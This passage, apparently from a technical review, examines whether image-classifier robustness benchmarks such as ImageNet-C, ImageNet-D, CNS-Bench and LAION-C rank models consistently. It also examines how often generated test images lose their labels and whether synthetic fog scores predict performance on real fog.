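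$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D, the rank differences in the table are 4, 0, 3, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 30, so $\rho = 1 - 180/120 = -0.5$. The same calculation gives 0.6 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-E, and −0.3 between ImageNet-D and ImageNet-E.

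Taken at face value, the results show that the filters rank models in a fairly similar order to the edited photographs, but in a different order from the generated images. The rankings from the two diffusion-based sets also differ from each other, so there is no single "realistic" ranking that ImageNet-C fails to reproduce.

Five networks are too few to support much of this. If their order were random, a rank correlation at least as far from zero as −0.5 would occur 45% of the time, and one at least as far from zero as 0.6 would occur 35% of the time. Only perfect agreement or a perfect reversal would be significant at the 5% level. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict accuracy on unfamiliar images, uses 27 ImageNet models and calculates that this number gives at least a 96.6% chance of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.7 or more.

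Some ranks also depend on only a few images. Of ImageNet-D's 4,835 images, the ordinary network classified about six more correctly than ANT did, and SIN classified about three more correctly than AugMix did. The margin of error for the gap between two networks is up to about 1.2 points. The ordinary network's 0.85-point lead over DeepAugment is within that margin, while its leads over SIN and AugMix are slightly larger than the margin. Hard-example mining left all five networks with scores near 10%, so their scores had little room to differ.

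The correlations also depend on choices that have nothing to do with realism. The next table recalculates them after one change at a time.

| Change to the calculation | C and D | C and E | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Swap the two near-ties on ImageNet-D | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Put ANT ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C, as Kar and colleagues found | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Use the larger improvement for SIN on ImageNet-C | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
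| Leave out ImageNet-E's adversarial backgrounds | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Rank ImageNet-D by accuracy drop | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The papers disagree about how much SIN improves on the ordinary network, and the difference is large enough to affect its rank. Zhang and colleagues give an mCE of 78.45 for SIN and 81.74 for the ordinary network, an improvement of 3.3 points. Li and colleagues quote 69.32 and 76.7, an improvement of 7.4 points. If SIN improved by 7.4 points in the first table, its mCE would be about 74.4 and it would move from fourth place to second.

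The last row changes the metric, because the first table gives plain accuracy for ImageNet-D but a drop in accuracy for ImageNet-E. If ImageNet-D is also scored by the drop from ImageNet accuracy, SIN moves from fourth place to first. This doesn't show that SIN is robust, because all five networks score about 9% or 10% on ImageNet-D. The drop therefore depends mostly on ImageNet accuracy, and SIN's is the lowest, at 63.4%.

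DeepAugment's result doesn't depend on the exact order of the models. It lowered mCE by 11.4 points on ImageNet-C but brought no measurable gain on ImageNet-D, so its improvement did not carry over to new backgrounds and materials. But the two benchmarks differ in what they change as well as in how realistic they look. Training on distorted pictures might not help a model recognize a bench in a swimming pool even if both test sets looked equally real.

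Training that targets a weakness found with ImageNet-E can also improve results on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with randomly swapped backgrounds to fix one such weakness, which raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-E from 83.7% to 85.0%. The training also lowered the network's mCE on ImageNet-C from 68.6 to 65.8, although it hadn't targeted noise or blur.

### Adversarial training

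Adversarial training protects a network against deliberate attacks by training it on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. On ImageNet-E, this training made models less robust.

| Edit | Drop, ordinary ResNet-50 | Drop, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 37.87 |
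| Object at 5% of the pixels | 21.26 | 25.51 |
| Object rotated | 25.12 | 31.96 |
| Average of all ten edits | 15.72 | 18.99 |

The adversarially trained network also started lower, with 82.0% accuracy on the original photographs compared with 92.7% for the ordinary network. Its average accuracy after editing was therefore about 14 points below the ordinary network's, a much larger gap than any between the augmentation methods. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when they trained against stronger attacks, which supports their view that adversarial training was responsible.

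The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy than the standard one on simpler backgrounds and in the control, and about the same on busy backgrounds. Most of the harm from adversarial training appeared when the object's size, position or angle changed, or when the background was misleading. These results show that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to such edits, but they don't compare the network's rank on ImageNet-C with its rank on ImageNet-E.

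### Networks of different designs

The five ResNet-50s are nearly the same network, so small effects can easily reorder them. Rankings are more stable among networks that differ more in quality. For the 14 standard classifiers in Li and colleagues' main comparison, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original photographs and robustness on ImageNet-E is about 0.88. For the 17 ordinary classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the correlation with ImageNet-D is 0.64 for ImageNet and 0.70 for ObjectNet.

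Models can still change order with a correlation of 0.64. Wide ResNet-50 scores higher than DenseNet-121 on ImageNet (69.1% to 63.1%) but lower on ImageNet-D (9.3% to 10.9%). The ImageNet-D gap of about 1.7 points is larger than the margin of error.

Swin's 15-point lead over ViT-B on PUG's varied backgrounds has parallels on other benchmarks. Swin-B loses 6.2 points on ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds, while ViT-B loses 8.4. Zhang and colleagues found that switching from a ViT to a Swin improved accuracy on ImageNet-D's backgrounds, though accuracy on its textures and materials fell slightly. Swin therefore does better than ViT on rendered, edited and generated backgrounds, but by very different amounts.

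CLIP's position changes much more. On ImageNet-D, a CLIP version of ViT-B scores 21.9% and an ordinary ViT-B scores 12.0%. But on the edited images of ImageNet-E, zero-shot CLIP averages about 61% and an ordinary ViT-B about 84%. Sampling error can't explain a reversal this large.

Realism doesn't explain the difference well either, since diffusion models helped make both sets. ImageNet-E keeps the animals from real ImageNet photographs, so networks trained on ImageNet have already been trained on very similar pictures of the same species and breeds. ImageNet-D's objects are generated, which removes some of that advantage. CLIP's lead on ImageNet-D probably doesn't come from how the images were selected, because three of the four surrogates used in the mining were CLIP networks, which should have put CLIP at a disadvantage.

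CNS-Bench provides a clearer example because it includes generated images with no shift. In Dünkel and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ViT-B outscores its CLIP counterpart by 76.8% to 67.7% on ImageNet photographs, but both score 87% on the unshifted generated images. The 9-point gap therefore disappears before the generator adds any snow. The benchmark's smaller set of classes may explain part of this change, as may its image filter, which relies partly on CLIP. A comparison of the two models on generated snow would need to account for the change.

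A single reversal in ranking can mislead, because it may depend on which version of a model was tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that the vision-language model LLaVa-NeXT scored lower on ImageNet-D than its predecessor, LLaVa-1.5 (64.8% compared with 72.0%), even though it did better on other tests. They see this as a sign that ImageNet-D measures something different. But the two models used different language models. A version of LLaVa-NeXT with the same language model as LLaVa-1.5 scored 72.9%, slightly above LLaVa-1.5.

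### Severity and the choice of score

Classifier rankings can also change as a single nuisance shift grows more severe. In CNS-Bench, an ordinary ViT outperforms the other architectures when the painting-style shift is mild but does worse than them when it is severe. The ranking stays the same at every severity of the cartoon-style shift. Dünkel and colleagues use such cases to argue that averaging over severities can hide important differences.

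Dünkel and colleagues' ranking chart treats two classifiers as tied if the ranges of one standard error around their accuracies overlap. This rule is lenient, because it would rank one of two equally good classifiers above the other about 16% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The figure should be lower here because all classifiers see the same images and tend to miss the same difficult ones. With several classifiers and scales, a few of the apparent changes in rank may be due to chance, though the team reports that some are statistically stable.

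The choice of score affects the ranking as much as the severity of the corruptions does. The table shows five architectures trained on the same data, ordered by corruption error. Both error measures in the table are scaled so that AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100. VMamba is a state-space model, which reads an image as a sequence of patches while updating a running summary.

| Network | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy at scale 2.5 | Corruption error | rCE |
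|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 80% | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | 87% | 69% | 0.569 | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues use the rCE for their main conclusions, that VMamba is the most robust of these networks and that DeiT3 is more robust than ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt has a lower corruption error than both, but its accuracy starts 2 points higher than DeiT3's and ends at about the same level, so it loses more. AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ in the same way on ImageNet-C's noise.

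A third method again puts ConvNeXt ahead of DeiT3. Dünkel and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a network's accuracy on shifted images from its clean accuracy, then checked which networks did better than predicted. The result seems to differ from the rCE because the two methods use different clean scores. The rCE subtracts errors on the unshifted generated images, where ConvNeXt leads by 2 points. The fitted line appears to use accuracy on ImageNet photographs, where the two networks are almost level at 83.8% and 83.7%. ConvNeXt's better accuracy on the generated images therefore counts against it in the rCE but helps it in the comparison with the fitted line.

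A researcher who adjusts for clean accuracy therefore has to say which clean images the adjustment is based on.

### Changes in order without added realism

Severity can reorder models on ImageNet-C too. Dünkel and colleagues applied its contrast filter to the same photographs at seven severity levels and found that the ranking of architectures by accuracy drop changed between levels. The filter is deterministic and uses no depth map or generator. The ranking also differed between kinds of ImageNet-C corruption. A change in ranking between ImageNet-C and a more realistic set could therefore come from a difference in severity or in the mix of corruptions.

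*Later Is Better* (2026) studies how to make transformers faster by reducing the number of image patches they process. It gives results for two small transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, on individual corruptions at the highest severity. The figures below are for the version that reduces the patches evenly across the network. The fog corruption comes from ImageNet-3DCC, and the others come from ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten further synthetic distortions.

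| Corruption | DeiT-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-based fog | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Sine waves | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Brownish noise | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Blue noise | 50.4% | 53.1% |

DeiT-S leads by about 7 points in depth-based fog, but it has almost the same lead on pictures overlaid with sine waves, which no camera would produce. The order reverses between two kinds of artificial noise. Each test used 5,000 images, which gives a margin of error of up to about 2 points, smaller than these gaps. The type of corruption clearly affects the ranking here, while its realism has no obvious effect. The paper's proposed change, reducing more patches in the later layers, improved both networks on average on both sets.

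The largest comparison of this kind uses deliberately unrealistic images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) cover photographs with stickers or geometric shapes, rebuild them as mosaics of other pictures, or break them into bent vertical lines. They argue that noise, blur and JPEG artefacts no longer test how networks handle unfamiliar distortions, because training sets of billions of web pictures already contain plenty of them.

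They compared the order of 40 strong models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's correlation was 0.66. Ignoring ties, 83% of the 780 pairs were in the same order on both sets and 17%, or about 130, were reversed. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so 0.66 isn't directly comparable with the earlier correlations.

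Two features of the comparison probably lowered the agreement. Li, Klein and colleagues included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which removed the weak models that would have been easy to rank. LAION-C also has 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat, while this version of ImageNet-C has 1,000. Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers made LAION-C large enough for a 3-point difference between models to be statistically significant.

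Training on a distortion can also change a model's rank. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large ViT on LAION-C's own distortions, and its accuracy on images covered with geometric shapes, at the mildest level, rose from 30.9% to 99.4%. If only one of two models was trained on a certain kind of fog, a test with that fog may reverse their order, whether the fog looks real or artificial.

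## Whether generated images still show the object they are labelled with

If a generated image labelled "space bar" shows a stapler, a good classifier will be marked wrong for predicting "stapler". Many such out-of-class images in a benchmark would make classifiers look weaker than they are.

### Why filters mostly keep labels true

Filters and depth-based corruptions start from a photograph that people have labelled and leave the object in place, so the label normally stays true. At extreme strengths, the label can still describe the scene but be impossible to recover from the picture. In fog with a visibility of 60 metres, only about 0.25% of the contrast of a ship 120 metres away gets through. Two parts of the ship that differed in brightness by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, would differ by only 0.001. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the ship disappears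 from the file.

Heavy occlusion has the same effect. A benchmark builder with a 3D model of the scene can limit how much of the object is hidden, but can't do this with generated fog. Dünkel and colleagues note that fog can severely occlude an object, whereas rain and snow only disturb the picture.

Filters also preserve labels that were already wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. Guo's figure of 11.1% comes from the same relabelling but excludes photographs on which annotators were unsure. They also found that 3.8% of the photographs show no object from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and all 75 of its ImageNet-C versions have the same label.

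Unlike these inherited errors, errors the generator introduces don't appear in the unchanged images, and they usually become more common as the change gets stronger. Subtracting the accuracy on unchanged images therefore doesn't correct for them.

### How a generator breaks a label

Some generated images do not show the object they are labelled with. The instructions that Dünkel and colleagues gave their annotators include two examples, one labelled "saxophone" that is unrecognisable as a saxophone and one labelled "hammerhead" that has none of the shark's features.

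In other cases, the generator replaces the object with something else. LANCE, which edits photographs by changing a word in their captions, turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". LANCE's caption filter allowed the change because "stapler" isn't close in meaning to "space bar", even though replacing the typewriter also removed its space bar. Prabhu and colleagues found that the filter also allowed a change from "typewriter" to "painting". In their hand check of 500 edited captions, the filter missed only 1.6% of those it should have discarded, but it checks only the caption, so it can't detect when the generator erases an object by accident.

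A generator can also produce an object that only partly fits its class. LANCE made a purple howler monkey, a colour no real one has. One CNS-Bench example has the size and shape of a ladybug but no black spots. An object's material can also make its label doubtful. A leather backpack is clearly a backpack, but a leather hammer couldn't drive a nail, and people may disagree about whether it is a hammer or a toy. Scoring such images as right or wrong hides that disagreement.

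### Images with two correct labels

The cartoon hen that a classifier calls a "comic book" is a different problem, because both labels may be correct. Ordinary photographs often have the same problem. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images in the ImageNet validation set contain objects from more than one class.

A new background can add a second correct label to an image. "Pier" and "barbershop" are both ImageNet classes, for example, so a generated image of a bench on a pier has two correct answers. Zhang and colleagues wanted each ImageNet-D image to show a single class, but the two questions they asked paid workers were only about the labelled object. A worker could truthfully answer yes to both questions about the bench without mentioning the pier.

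Kisel and colleagues accept any of an image's correct labels, which works for a photograph of several objects but may be too lenient for style changes. If "comic book" counts as correct for every cartoon, a classifier could get full marks by always giving that answer, without recognising any of the objects drawn. Volkov and colleagues instead attach a "rendition" mark to toys, drawings and other imitations, so that researchers can score them separately. A benchmark of cartoons could likewise report how often a classifier identifies the object, how often it identifies the style, and how often it identifies neither.

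The rule for which answers count as correct can matter more than the label corrections. Guo rescored the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that models get wrong. Adding the newly found classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the photographs that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only classes that people had found in the picture raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the model gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right, where it had agreed with a wrong label.

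### What people found when they checked

Builders of all three generated benchmarks asked people whether the labels were still right, but they asked different questions.

| Benchmark | Who checked | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANCE | 15 people, 50 images | Is the original label still plausible? | 95% yes |
| ImageNet-D | 679 paid workers, 1,540 tasks | Can you recognise the object, or could you use it as that object? | 91.09% agreement on a sample |
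| CNS-Bench | 7 people, 300 images, two people per image | Does the image show the class? | 1% out-of-class after filtering |

The LANCE figure is based on 50 images, ten for each type of edit. Labels most often remained valid when an adjective changed (99%) and least often when the background or the type of picture changed (93% each), though differences this small could easily be chance. With so few images, the true share of invalid labels could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. "Plausible" is also a lenient standard, since the people judging already knew the label.

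ImageNet-D's criterion is broader because it also accepts anything workers could use as the labelled object, and objects of different classes can share a use. For example, a person could serve soup with a deep spoon or a small saucepan, but neither is a ladle. Workers were also warned in the first question to expect rare backgrounds, textures, materials or styles, whereas a classifier gets no such warning and has to pick the right name from a long list.

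The 91.09% agreement could mean that about 9% of the labels are bad, if all the workers rejected the same images, or that the majority accepted every label, if the rejections were spread evenly across the images. The workers also can't have given ten valid answers for each of the 4,835 images, since even at 20 images per task, 1,540 tasks produce only 30,800 answers, enough for 3,080 images. Some labels may therefore depend mainly on the graduate students who did the first round of checks.

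The CNS-Bench result is the most reassuring because it comes from a random sample of the finished benchmark. Three of the 300 sampled images were out of class, which is compatible with a true share between about 0.2% and 2.9%. But the sample covers all six scales, so only about 50 of the images had the strongest change. If all three out-of-class images were among those 50, the share would be about 6% at the strongest scale, where accuracy drops most.

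### How much 5% of bad labels could cost

Prabhu and colleagues consider their failures too rare to explain much of the drop in accuracy. The drop is small too, however. Suppose that a share $q$ of the edited images is invalid and that the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its observed accuracy is then

$$a_{\text{observed}} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{valid}}$$

where $a_{\text{valid}}$ is its accuracy on the images whose labels are still right. ResNet-50 scored 74.01% on LANCE's images. With $q = 0.05$, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 74.01 / 0.95 = 77.91%. The drop from the original 79.86% would then be 1.95 points instead of 5.85, so about 4 points would come from the labels. The table repeats the calculation for the other classifiers.

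| Classifier | Reported drop | Drop on valid images, if 5% are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 1.95 |
| ViT-B | 6.42 | 2.26 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 7.98 | 5.44 |

Bad labels lower an accurate classifier's score more, because it would have classified more of those images correctly. Correcting for them removes ConvNeXt's drop completely but leaves most of CLIP's. ResNet-50's drop on the valid images would be 4.3 points if 2% of the images were invalid, and zero if 15% were. The sample of 50 images can't distinguish between these rates.

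The calculation probably overstates the damage, because a classifier can still answer "space bar" for a picture without one, based on the desk or the remaining keys, and be marked correct. The images with a random word changed also suggest this. ResNet-50 lost only about 1 point on them, so if 5% of them were also invalid, it can't have failed on nearly all of the invalid ones. Random changes may destroy the object less often, though. The direct solution is to have people check every image, which is feasible because LANCE has only 781.

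### Mining multiplies rare errors

In ImageNet-D, keeping only the pictures that a model fails to recognise can raise the share of wrong labels before the human check. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.79% of the generated pictures with new backgrounds, so it failed on about 4.2%. If only 1% of the pictures had a wrong label, a set of 10,000 would contain 100 mislabelled pictures, and CLIP would fail on 421. If it disagreed with all 100 wrong labels, they would make up 24% of its failures.

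CLIP may agree with some wrong labels. In Guo's experiments, a typical single ImageNet classifier failed on only 53% of the wrongly labelled photographs. If CLIP failed at the same rate, wrong labels would make up 13% of its failures. That share would be even lower if the generator made fewer errors, but higher if three more networks also had to fail.

Guo's results for CIFAR-10 show that mining is especially risky when the images are easy. In this collection of tiny photographs, people disagree with 0.8% of the test labels, and good classifiers make very few mistakes. The strictest screens kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. Before mining, ImageNet-D's images were also easy for CLIP, so they may resemble CIFAR-10 more than ImageNet in this respect.

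The human check then has to remove most of that quarter. In Guo's study, an annotator reviewing photographs with known label errors accepted 29% of the wrong labels. If ImageNet-D's checkers missed errors at the same rate and kept every valid picture, about 8% of the final labels would be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because ten workers should do better than one annotator and many of Guo's test cases involved classes that are hard to tell apart. Nobody seems to have published an independent relabelling of ImageNet-D that would settle the figure.

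### How CNS-Bench filters its images

Dünkel and colleagues needed an automatic filter for their 420,000 generated images. To develop it, they generated about 18,000 images in snow and cartoon styles, after removing starting noises that failed even without a shift. They accepted an image without human review if DINOv2 and at least one of three ImageNet classifiers recognised it and its CLIP match was good enough. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining images, about 2,700, as "class", "partly class" or "not class", with two people judging each image.

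The table is calculated from their counts. There were 2,966 images at every scale.

| Scale | Sent to people | Not judged clearly in class | Share of all images at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 11 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 153 | 60 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 487 | 226 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 823 | 468 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 1,237 | 856 | 28.9% |

The last column includes images that only partly show the class, so it overstates the share that are completely out-of-class. Its values still rise steeply, so on an unfiltered benchmark, much of the apparent loss of accuracy at strong scales could come from objects that have partly or wholly disappeared.

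The filter applies four similarity tests:

1. CLIP compares the image with the text "A picture of a bus", for example.
2. CLIP compares it with a text that also names the shift, such as "A picture of a bus in heavy snow".
3. CLIP compares it with the unshifted image from the same series.
4. DINOv2 makes the same comparison between the two images.

The filter removes an image if it fails at least two of these tests. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that the test alone would catch more than 90% of out-of-class images. Thresholds this strict also catch many valid images, and requiring two failures spares some of them. On the labelled data, the combined filter removed 88% of out-of-class images and 12% of valid ones. A filter based only on CLIP's match between image and text removed 90% of out-of-class images and 36% of valid ones.

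Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated images are out-of-class, a share between those at scales 2 and 2.5 in the table.

| | No filter | CLIP text filter | CNS-Bench filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images left | 200 | 20 | 24 |
| Valid images left | 800 | 512 | 704 |
| Out-of-class share | 20% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Valid images discarded | 0 | 288 | 96 |

The CLIP and CNS-Bench filters leave a similar share of invalid images, but the CLIP filter discards three times as many valid ones, which are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the valid images and none of the invalid ones, and that it misclassifies a third of the valid images each filter discards. Compared with its accuracy of 80% on all valid images, it would score 64% with no filter, 79% with the CNS-Bench filter and 84% with the CLIP filter.

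Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on CLIP-filtered images than on images that people had approved. On images from their own filter, its accuracy curve was close to the one for the human-approved images.

An error rate of 12% per image has a larger effect on whole series, because CNS-Bench keeps a series only if all six images pass. If the errors on the five shifted images were independent, only 53% of valid series would survive. Neighbouring images look alike, so their errors should coincide more often and the real loss should be smaller. The filter may still have removed many valid but difficult series.

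### Testing CLIP on images that CLIP approved

CNS-Bench also tests CLIP and DINOv2 as classifiers. A valid picture of a snowy bus that CLIP can't match with the word "bus" may be removed before CLIP is tested on it, while a picture that only ResNet-50 misclassifies stays in. This probably favours CLIP, but Dünkel and colleagues don't measure the effect.

The filter's design suggests that any advantage would be larger for CLIP than for DINOv2. Three of the four tests use CLIP, so an image can be removed for failing CLIP tests alone. The other test uses DINOv2, and an image that fails it is removed only if it also fails a CLIP test.

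The results are consistent with this inference but don't prove it. Between the unshifted images and the strongest shift, accuracy fell by 6 points for a CLIP version of ViT-B, 9 for DINOv2's base model and 12 for DeiT3-B. However, CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images than DeiT3, which alone could make them more robust.

Dünkel and colleagues had a good reason to filter with CLIP and DINOv2. Neither was trained on ImageNet labels, whereas a filter built from ImageNet classifiers would have favoured the many ImageNet classifiers in the study. Their best evidence against bias is that the accuracy curves for the filtered images follow those for the human-labelled images. But they show this comparison for ResNet-50, which isn't part of the filter and so wouldn't benefit if the filter favoured its own networks. Running CLIP and DINOv2 on both sets of images would test for that bias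 directly. If CLIP's accuracy fell further on the human-labelled set while ResNet-50's stayed the same, the filter would be favouring CLIP.

### Vision-language models as label checkers

Newer vision-language models, unlike CLIP, can follow an instruction such as "answer no if the labelled object is missing". *AutoVDC* (2025) uses such models to find labelling mistakes when cleaning vision datasets. It also describes an earlier tool, ClipGrader, that adapts CLIP to find errors in object detection labels.

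Guo tested two strong models from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, against human labels. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models rejected its label. In the table, precision is the share of these rejected labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that both models rejected.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet photographs | 0.68 | 0.47 |
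| ImageNet photographs that classifiers get wrong | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that an annotator had found in ImageNet-A's web photographs. A single annotator isn't a perfect reference, but the result shows that a checker's accuracy on one set of pictures doesn't carry over to another, so its accuracy on generated pictures would need a separate test.

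People and models seem to label images better together than alone. Kisel and colleagues took difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators and asked the annotators to look again, without revealing where each suggested label came from. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to theirs in about half of the cases. They did not accept it in the rest, which is why the model shouldn't have the final word. Volkov and colleagues now give annotators the models' suggestions in a second round of checking.

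Correcting labels can also change how different kinds of model compare. On 625 relabelled ImageNet classes, with any correct label accepted, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a classifier trained with ImageNet labels, barely changed from 90.1%, so the gap between them shrank from about 14 points to 8. Kisel and colleagues found that the models that depended least on ImageNet's training labels gained the most. A generated benchmark takes its labels from prompts, so a classifier shouldn't score higher on it for having learned ImageNet's particular mistakes, though it can score higher for making the same mistakes as the generator.

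Using models to correct labels can reintroduce the circularity of the CLIP filter. On ImageNet-Hard, 22 image-text models scored 3.7 points below the level predicted by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy with the original labels, but 2.1 points above it with the corrected labels. The two vision-language models corrected about half of the benchmark, choosing among classes suggested partly by another image-text model. On the half that people relabelled, the 22 models still scored below the predicted level.

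### Correcting a score with a small human sample

A builder doesn't have to choose between checking every image by hand and trusting a model. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, runs an automatic checker on all the images and uses a small human-labelled sample to correct its bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j \in \text{unlabelled}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j \in \text{labelled}} \left(Z_j - \lambda g_j\right)$$

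Here $Z_j$ is the human verdict on image $j$ and $g_j$ is the checker's, with 1 for an invalid label and 0 for a valid one. $L$ images have both verdicts and $U$ have only the checker's. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the checker.

For example, suppose people check 400 random images out of 10,000 and reject 8%. The checker rejects 5.5% of the same 400 and 5% of the other 9,600. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated share of invalid labels is 5% + (8% − 5.5%) = 7.5%. The formula adds 2.5 percentage points because the checker rejected that many fewer of the 400 images than people did.

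Adding a checker can reduce the margin of error only modestly. If the checker in this example has about the same precision and recall as Guo's two models had on random photographs, the margin shrinks from 2.7 points with the human sample alone to 2.4. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same margin of error without a checker. In the example, the 400 labels have an effective sample size of about 480, or about 550 with the best choice of $\lambda$. A more accurate checker would save more human labelling.

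A poorly scaled checker can make the estimate much worse. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 human labels recording which language-model answers people preferred. Using raw automatic scores gave an average squared error almost 350 times that of using the human labels alone. Rescaling the scores first removed much of the problem. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample, using the automatic scores to organise it, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

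That advice suits generated images because their bad labels cluster in predictable places. A builder could group the images by severity and by the checker's result, have people check a larger share of the suspicious ones, and weight the results to represent the full set. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses a similar approach to audit test sets for vision-language models, including some with edited images. It examines the items that nearly all models answer against their label and estimates the error rate of the rest from a control sample. It estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, which tests whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, has a wrong or ambiguous label. One ambiguous case is a dining table hidden under plates.

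A benchmark needs both the share of images that are valid and the share that are both valid and correctly classified. Dividing the second by the first gives accuracy on the valid images, and people can estimate both shares by checking a sample. For a graded benchmark such as CNS-Bench, they would have to check a sample at every scale. An average correction would be too large for light snow and too small for heavy snow, which would distort the curve that the benchmark is meant to measure.

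## Whether scores on these benchmarks predict performance on real images

Even if every image is labelled correctly, a classifier may be more or less accurate on generated snow than on real snow. To find out, a researcher has to test the same networks on the artificial change and on real photographs of that change, then compare the scores.

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets out this comparison for synthetic pictures of faces. The scores on synthetic images don't have to equal those on real ones, but a network that ranks higher on one set should also rank higher on the other. The paper measures order with Spearman's rank correlation and adds Pearson's correlation, which shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

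$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are network $i$'s scores on the artificial and the real images, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. Suppose three networks score 50%, 60% and 70% in artificial fog and 30%, 35% and 40% in real fog. Both correlations are 1, and the network that does best in artificial fog also does best in real fog. But the scores in artificial fog are 25 points higher on average, so they are a poor guide to how often that network will fail in real fog.

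Scores on artificial and real fog can also be highly correlated simply because a network that does well on clear images usually does well on foggy ones. An artificial test is therefore worth building only if its scores predict performance in real conditions better than scores on ordinary clean images do.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how a broad group of ImageNet classifiers score on depth-based or generated weather and how they perform on real images. The closest evidence comes from segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on.

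### Synthetic and real fog on the road

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in clear weather. The real test images came from ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The final score is the average over all classes.

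To make artificial test images, the researchers trained ControlNet, an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a given layout. They gave it the pixel labels of real Cityscapes scenes and captions ending in phrases such as "in fog", so the same labels applied to the generated images. The generator never trained on ACDC. For comparison, they used the depth-based fog simulator of Sakaridis and colleagues and the fog filter from ImageNet-C.

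| Test images | Correlation with scores in real fog |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C fog filter | 0.70 |
| Generated fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Clean Cityscapes photographs | 0.78 |
| Depth-based fog | 0.82 |
| Generated fog, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.89 |

Scores on the fog filter predicted scores on real fog less well than scores on clean photographs did. Depth-based fog did slightly better than clean photographs, but its correlation was only 0.04 higher, which may be chance with 40 networks. The gap between the filter and Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, is much harder to attribute to chance. Based on the squared correlations, the filter accounts for 49% of the variation in real-fog scores and Stable Diffusion XL accounts for 79%.

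Generated images improved predictions more where the change from clean photographs was larger. Scores on night images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on real night images, more than twice the correlation for clean photographs. The correlations for generated rain and snow were 0.86 and 0.85. In fog, scores on clean photographs already predicted much of the ranking, so an artificial test could add less.

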